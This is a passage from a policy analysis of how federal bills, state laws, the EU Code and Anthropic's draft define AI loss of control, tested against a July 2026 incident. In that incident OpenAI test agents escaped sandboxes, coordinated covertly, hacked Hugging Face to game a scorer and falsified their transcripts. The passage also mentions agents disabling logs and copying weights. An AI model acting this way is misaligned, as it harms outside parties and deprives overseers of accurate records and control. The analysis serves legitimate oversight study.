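Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so the hospital agent that ignored an order to halt would probably have caused a covered incident before any patient's monitor failed. The word "intention" in the third kind will cause trouble, because officials would have to establish what a model intended. SB 1047's test, which was based on criminal law, had the same weakness. Officials could usually avoid the question by relying on a hidden action.

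In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorization, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. This list is much narrower than the one in the 2025 bill, which would have counted a library chatbot writing a birthday poem as a loss of control.

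The database agent that switched off its log is harder to classify. Its conduct matches the examples, but it was pursuing its operators' goal of a faster database. A developer could argue that the examples only illustrate the pursuit of unintended goals, so an agent that uses forbidden methods to pursue an intended goal does not qualify. The definition would be clearer if any one of the four examples were enough.

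The bill excludes everything that happens in red-teaming or "other structured testing", a much wider exception than SB 53's. Homeland security officials would not learn of a model that switched off its log during a programming test and lied about it. Companies could test freely, but the government would miss some of the earliest warnings.

If the secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order any proportionate response. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

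The bill appears to leave out models that a company uses only internally, because it covers technology that companies make available to others. Its orders also go to the company, which may be unable to reach a copy that a model has made of itself on someone else's server.

### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees.

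The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. The definition opens with the same words as the copy of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, sets the same harm threshold, and lists nearly the same three ways a model could cause that harm, including by "evading control" of its developer or user. The main change is that it adds help with cyber weapons to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

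The bill's duty to report incidents differs from California's and closes the largest gap in the state laws. Those laws require developers to report a loss of control, or a theft or leak of weights, only if it killed or injured someone. Obernolte and Trahan dropped that condition. The developer whose coding agent copied its weights to a rented server over a weekend would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding out, even though an engineer had already deleted the copy.

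The bill also does not define "loss of control" or set a harm threshold for it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes the phrase to cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. That is a sensible reading, but the phrase could also cover an agent that keeps editing a file for a minute after its user tells it to stop. Because penalties run up to $1 million a day for each violation, a cautious developer would report such minor incidents too, and officials would have to pick out the serious ones. The injury condition in the state laws solved this problem crudely. A definition like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, with some measure of seriousness, would solve it better.

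Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess them continuously, including their internal use of models. Officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the three state laws set no such minimums. The evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test works poorly for loss of control because experts disagree so widely about its probability that two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

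### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose an evaluator learns that a company's new model, which only its staff use, has been copying itself into customers' cloud accounts and suppressing the alerts. The evaluator concludes that the copies could disable enough hospitals and power stations to pass the harm threshold.

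1. The evaluator must refer the matter to the secretary by 4 March.
2. On 5 March the secretary issues a provisional order to stop using the model. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if there is no time.
3. The company has until 15 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
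4. The provisional order lapses on 19 April at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order, which lasts 90 days, and needs a fresh finding for each renewal.

Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so the government could act within a day and defend its decision later. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

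An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, any later model trained substantially on the first one's outputs. Covering later models matters for control because a model with hidden aims might pass them on to a successor. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop copies running on other people's computers.

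The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the secretary could act against a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away. Companies would argue that "imminent" must add some further requirement. Congress should settle this in the text, because waiting for visible harm may be too late in the case of loss of control.

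The act would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out export controls like those imposed in June on Anthropic's newest models, depending on whether officials acted because they feared a catastrophe. The June controls led the company to cut off all users because it could not tell foreigners from Americans in real time.

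### What would happen to state law

Pre-emption, the power of Congress to displace state laws, was part of this negotiation from the start. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model. In June the two published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to the congressional reporter Mollenkamp. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that states would have kept control over how people use AI but not over how companies build it, and that critics think control over building it matters most for safety.

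The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its pre-emption has no end date. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, the disclosure of catastrophic risks or the reporting of incidents, which expressly include loss of control over a deployed model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. Without that summary, a state could argue that the word "new" exempts obligations it had already imposed.

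States would keep the power to apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect children. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers who break the reporting rules. California's whistleblower protections would probably remain, because they fall outside the three subjects. States might also be able to pass a flat ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York's legislators gave up, because it requires neither a disclosure nor an audit.

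For loss of control, the exchange would favour the public at first, since the federal duty covers escapes that injure nobody. But if federal officials later ignored the reports, or a future Congress restored the injury condition, no state could fill the gap. New York's new office, for example, could not use its rule-making power to require more reports. Opposition also extends beyond Democrats. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

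### The Senate draft and the proposal for a ban

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, worked on a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill based on what two Senate aides and others told Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

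The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have, so it was unclear whether the bill would cover loss of control. Cruz wrote that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Mitt Romney's 2024 plan had listed more risks but also omitted loss of control. A general duty of care could still cover it. If a model escaped and caused a disaster, a court could ask whether a careful developer would have prevented the escape. Such a duty helps less before release, because the developer has to guess what a court would later find careless.

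Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed a much simpler measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. He argued on the Senate floor in early December that many of the best-informed people say the technology cannot be controlled, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Sanders rejects the other proposals' assumption that officials can recognise a dangerous model and stop it in time. Under a ban, nobody would have to decide whether a particular model had evaded control.

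A ban would still require someone to decide which models are superintelligent. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 defines superintelligence by whether a system matches people at most cognitive tasks, which a developer may not know until it has trained the system. An enforceable ban would probably need a limit that applies before training, such as a compute threshold, though such limits become outdated.

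### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill among lawmakers. Anthropic had published a policy framework in June that called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block dangerous models. It listed biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development as the risks to address, according to Quartz (2026). A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft bill put the framework's proposals into legislative form.

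Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The fourth risk in the June framework, AI that speeds up AI research, is not on this list. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the wording mirrors SB 53. The table compares the two, using press accounts for Anthropic's column.

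| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | The same | The same |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber weapons | Biological |
| Conduct by the model | Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful oversight | The same | Cyberattacks |
| Control | Evading the developer or user | The same | Evading the developer |
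| What the definition governs | What developers must assess, disclose and report | The same duties, plus emergency orders | When the government may block a model |

Omitting the user from the definition narrows the third route. California's definition covers the agent that ignored hospital staff. If the press accounts follow the draft's wording, Anthropic's definition would cover that agent only if the developer had also lost control of it.

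The last row matters more because the same figures serve different purposes in the two texts. In SB 53, they determine what companies must write about, and a developer can meet that requirement by publishing a framework. California chose this high threshold to keep the paperwork proportionate. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to prove that a model poses that much danger before they could stop it.

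Under the draft bill, independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the companies they assess, would report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but it would have to prove its case and could not suspend the model itself. No other federal agency or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

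Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In a fuller comparison, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he found the draft better on auditors because it would require companies to employ them continuously and give them better access to information. He found it much weaker on emergency shutdowns and on rule-making, which he called "almost nonexistent". He said even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they distrusted the executive branch, because those are the powers that a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse.

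Anthropic has grounds for that distrust. The administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, and the export controls in June took its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz read the same facts more harshly, arguing that the company fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, another critic he quotes, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

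Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without asking a judge, and the draft would forbid other agencies to act alone. But the FRONTIER Act would also bar the president and agencies from using other routes. The difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and justify the order later, while under Anthropic's draft the model keeps running until a judge agrees to stop it.

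A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short. The burden of proof is the greater obstacle. When a model has just escaped, the company has most of the evidence about what it can do, and the department would have to persuade the court that more than 50 casualties were both foreseeable and imminent. Judicial approval is a sensible protection against a vindictive president, but a law could provide that protection by letting an order take effect at once and lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it.

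Anthropic's position on state law drew criticism too. It had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so its proposal to override state law fits that position only if the draft counts as strong. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised revisions within four days of the leak. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) said the company, long seen as the promoter of safety, was now on the defensive.

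### The autumn and the elections

The summer's incidents made members of Congress more willing to talk about losing control of AI. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger to computer systems. A year earlier they had spoken mostly about national security, jobs and civil liberties. Lieu wanted his kill switch legislation passed before the end of the year. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers of both parties as worried about developers losing control of their models.

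Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess ending after the November elections, and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party could pass a bill there alone. Sources told Gold that the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that the three senators had been close to a deal, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold.

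Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, as Romney's did two years earlier, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats have mostly resisted pre-emption of state law, so companies that want it had a reason to seek a deal in the weeks after the election, while Republicans still controlled both chambers. Mowshowitz had warned of such a deal, and saw Anthropic's draft as the kind of bill safety advocates would have to fight.

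The change of party control does not make a strong law certain. Trump remains president and can veto bills, and the Associated Press found in early December that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with a legislative framework the White House issued in March, which covers subjects including children, electricity prices, intellectual property and censorship. As he summarised it, the framework does not mention control, so Democrats who want a law on loss of control would have to add the subject themselves. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, was more hopeful than a year before, because the public had become engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Overriding those laws would remove that pressure,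 so they are also the strongest bargaining tool that supporters of regulation have.

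## The definitions compared and tested on the Hugging Face break-in

On 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing finished a break-in at Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. Nobody had told them to do it, nobody was hurt, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its agents were responsible. Until then, legislators had mostly relied on laboratory experiments and imagined cases when they argued about loss of control. The definitions written since 2023 differ on whether this real case counts.

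### The definitions side by side

| Text | What it covers | Whose control | Harm threshold | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Capability: evading control by deception or obfuscation | Any human's | None | Report to the Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Capability or propensity to evade oversight | Any human's | None | None for companies | Non-binding |
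| EU AI Act (2024) | Self-replication and "issues of control", in a recital | Not specified | Significant impact on the EU market | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | In force |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Risk from being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Any human's | None in the definition | Assess, set risk tiers, mitigate, report incidents | In use; companies choose whether to sign |
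| SB 1047 (2024) | Event: crime-like conduct under limited oversight | Whoever supervises the model | Mass casualties or $500 million | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, incident reports | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315: catastrophic risk | Risk of an event in which a model evades control | Developer or user | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force in California; New York follows in 2027, Illinois in 2028 |
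| The same three laws: critical safety incident | Event: loss of control, or deception of the developer | Not specified; developer | Death or injury; higher catastrophic risk | Report to the state | In force in California; the others follow in January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Event: any of seven kinds of behaviour | Designer or operator | None for six of the seven | Submit models for testing | In committee |
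| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Event: resisting shutdown, concealment, unintended goals | Developer or operator | None for these | Keep the ability to shut down; obey orders | Pending in the House |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Event for reports; risk of an event for emergency orders | Not specified; developer or user | None for reports; more than 50 people or $1 billion for orders | Report within 72 hours; obey orders | Pending in the House |
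| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Risk of an event in which a model evades control | Developer | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Obey a court's suspension order | Under revision, with no sponsor announced |

The American texts since 2024 mostly describe events rather than capabilities. Those that would let officials halt a model usually also set a harm threshold, though the Kill Switch Act does not.

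The difference between losing the developer's control and losing the user's does not matter in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both.

### What happened in July

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company ran two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure how well they could attack software with some safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which drove most of the attack, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolated environments without access to the open internet.

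*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside account published the same day, drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some received exercises that required them to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these exercises began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents at work and set up a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

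Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed primarily aimed at learning how the scorer worked. Most of the agents were not after the answers. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the code that proves an exercise has been solved. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code improperly, a check OpenAI had not built. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

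Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues are the better source on motive because they could read the agents' reasoning. However, they relied on "often-unreliable" AI tools to review it, and their data lacked a small part of the activity.

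Between 11 and 13 July the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI had received warnings. In May, agents in other training runs left notes for one another in a shared software service, and an internal team noticed some of the notes, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over the service, and it shut down that installation and added protections. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

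The attack died down before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity on the board dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems led the company to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. It stopped the evaluation, blocked the benchmark and removed accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family.

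### The break-in under each definition

| Definition | Does the break-in fit? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | No | There was a clear way to regain control |
| Executive Order 14110 | Probably | The models' hacking ability alone could qualify them |
| Seoul statement | Yes | Agents got round safeguards and falsified records |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Doubtful | The Act defines incidents by serious harm |
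| EU Code, loss of control | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| SB 1047, critical harm | No | The damage was far below $500 million |
| SB 1047, safety incident | Probably | The controls on the models failed |
| SB 53, catastrophic harm | No | The harm was far below the threshold |
| SB 53, loss-of-control incident | No | Nobody was hurt |
| SB 53, deception incident | Arguable | Agents falsified records, but the added risk is disputed |
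| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents exceeded their intended scope |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | The bill excludes structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act, incident report | Probably | The bill requires no injury |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Probably not | There was little sign of an imminent catastrophe |
| Anthropic's draft, court suspension | Probably not | The same threshold applies |

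The New York and Illinois laws would give the same results as SB 53, because they use the same definitions.

OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and did once it knew what was happening. Nobody lost control by the strictest definition. The EU Code's broader definition also covers a failure to direct a model reliably. OpenAI was not reliably directing the agents, because they left their isolated environments and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

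Even OpenAI's ability to shut the agents down was less reliable than it looks. The company responded twelve days after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July, and took another nine days to find the last version. Stopping an agent also did not undo everything it had made possible. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to a service inside OpenAI.

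The AI Kill Switch Act gives the oddest result. Hiding actions from monitoring would normally count as a covered incident, but the bill's exception for structured testing could exclude the break-in. The better reading is that an attack on an outside company is not part of a structured test, even if it began in one. The drafters should make this explicit by ending the exception where a model leaves its test environment. The bill also appears to leave out models for internal use, so it would probably cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model that did most of the harm.

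### California's exception for tests

Because the break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, only SB 53's provision on deception could have required a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that provision's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of them uncertain.

The first condition, that the model deceived its developer, now looks met. Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did, but the August findings largely resolve that question. Agents researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found successful fakes, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and not the company, but the company ran the scorer, and the transcripts were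 its record of what the agents did.

The exception for tests designed to elicit deception does not change that, because OpenAI designed this test to elicit hacking. The company could argue that escaping a closed environment is a form of hacking, but ExploitGym does not measure whether a model falsifies transcripts. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exception arguably did not apply.

The condition that the episode must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed to the limited financial harm and the absence of injuries, and noted that most improvements in AI capabilities increase risk to some degree. However, SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among its routes to catastrophe, and about 700 agents had carried one out without their developer noticing. The condition also concerns what an incident shows about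 future risk, not how much harm it caused. These points make a reasonable case for reporting, but a court could rule either way.

California's officials decided that SB 53 did not apply. On 10 August Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the evidence about falsified transcripts came out. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

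Scott Wiener, then running for Congress, said that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill counted a critical failure of a model's controls as a safety incident even if the model had deceived no one. However, the failure also had to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

### What OpenAI reported

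OpenAI told Hugging Face about its findings on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed the hack only after the FBI had learned of it. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. A spokesperson said separately that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

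The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). That was within the five days the Code gives signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's spokesman gave no details, so it is unclear whether the notification was a formal report under the Code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission did confirm an incident report about another case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages.

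On 29 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Some of them concerned the safety and security of models (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents. Anthropic had found that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests.

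Experts doubted that the Act covers tests run before a model goes on sale, but a Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model broke out and affected the EU market. The official's argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for the internal model.

California eventually acted under much older laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He does not need a definition of loss of control to win. He seeks an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI said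 the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Whether OpenAI lost control 80 times, 27 times or never depends on how serious an event must be to count. Stix and colleagues, in their *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
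- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost to rate both the severity of the harm and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. They drew the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold in a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion.

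The scale is logarithmic. An event that costs *D* dollars scores 100 × log(*D*) / log(550 trillion), which puts the line at 62 out of 100. An event costing $20 million, a seventieth of the cost at that line, would still score about 50. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, so the events researchers had described in most detail were far larger than anything that had happened.

On this scale the Hugging Face break-in was almost certainly a deviation. The EU Code's definition and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both cover deviations. Stix and colleagues say the Code's wording arguably covers a model that cheats on a test, and a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of damage, close to where bounded loss of control begins. The 2025 definition in the *International AI Safety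 Report* covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which excludes all deviations and perhaps some bounded cases. An EU official could therefore be right to say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and a Californian official could be right to say that no reportable loss of control had happened.

The scale is less useful for persistence, because the researchers used the same cost estimate for both ratings. They acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. A copy of a model running unnoticed on a rented server might cost nobody anything for months, so it would score as a deviation even if it were very hard to stop.

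### How an organisation loses control

In the safety-engineering method that Barrett and colleagues use, an organisation loses control when its people, procedures and machines together move outside safe limits. An analyst examines how the people in charge make decisions, what they believe is happening, what sensors inform them, how they can intervene, and what delays occur in between.

OpenAI's means of intervening worked, and its sensors worked at least some of the time, since the June alert led responders to the right evaluation. The main weakness was in what the people in charge knew. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board when they dealt with the July outage. They allowed tests to resume two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face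 breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

Bonta takes this view further and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth before safety. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, then in September attributed it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). Bonta's and OpenAI's explanations are compatible, because the models' training helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face and the company's procedures help explain why nobody stopped them.

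The legal definitions deal mostly with the model's behavior. SB 53's deception provision depends on what a model did to its developer, regardless of whether the developer had ignored an alert two weeks before. The law covers a developer's own failures mainly through the developer's safety framework. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues could not fill this gap because it did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident. The engineering method is also limited here because Barrett and colleagues had not yet extended it to systems with many AI agents.

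### Broad definitions or harm thresholds

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a dangerous state, from the loss that may follow. Legislators have to choose which of the two triggers a duty. The EU Code's definition describes a hazard, while SB 53's thresholds are mostly based on losses.

The best argument for a broad definition comes from the weeks before the break-in, when agents escaped their restrictions and took over a shared service before they harmed any outside company. A duty to report such events could have alerted officials to OpenAI's weaknesses in June. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often need a report to find out whether an incident shows a higher risk, so it makes little sense to require reports only when a company already knows that it does. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack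 "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

A broad definition covers too much else. Arnold and Llerena cite earlier METR research which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, nearly every such attempt would be a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for this one evaluation, and officials could not read a report on every attempt.

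Broad duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Wijk and colleagues knew while writing and editing their findings that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders to investigate. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reduce this deterrent by making clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

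Harm thresholds are easier to enforce because a court can count casualties and dollars, whereas terms like "evading" and "deception" lead to disputes about what a model intended. They also protect companies from officials who might shut down a product for political reasons. But they may apply only after the harm has occurred. Nobody could have shown on 11 July that the agents were about to injure more than 50 people, so neither the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders nor Anthropic's draft would have stopped them. Defining the threshold as a risk of harm should help in principle, but under the state laws the developer estimates that risk.

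Arnold and Llerena propose a broad definition for incidents that companies would report briefly, sometimes in periodic or aggregated reports, and narrow definitions for more demanding duties. This is the most sensible answer, and the FRONTIER Act partly follows it by requiring reports even when no one is injured and allowing emergency orders only when a catastrophe is looming. But "loss of control" remains undefined, so companies would still have to guess which deviations to report.

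A law could reduce the guesswork by requiring a report whenever a model uses systems or accounts that neither its developer nor its user had permission to use. Officials would not have to decide what the model intended or estimate future casualties. The rule would not apply to a library chatbot that wrote a poem. It would cover the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's three cases, and an earlier episode on 26 May, when OpenAI agents in an unrelated training run used other people's exposed login details to create a repository on Hugging Face.

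Such a rule would miss a model that deceives its developer without leaving the company's own computers, so SB 53's deception provision would still be needed, preferably without its catastrophic-risk condition. Any reporting rule also depends on the company noticing what its agents do. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.
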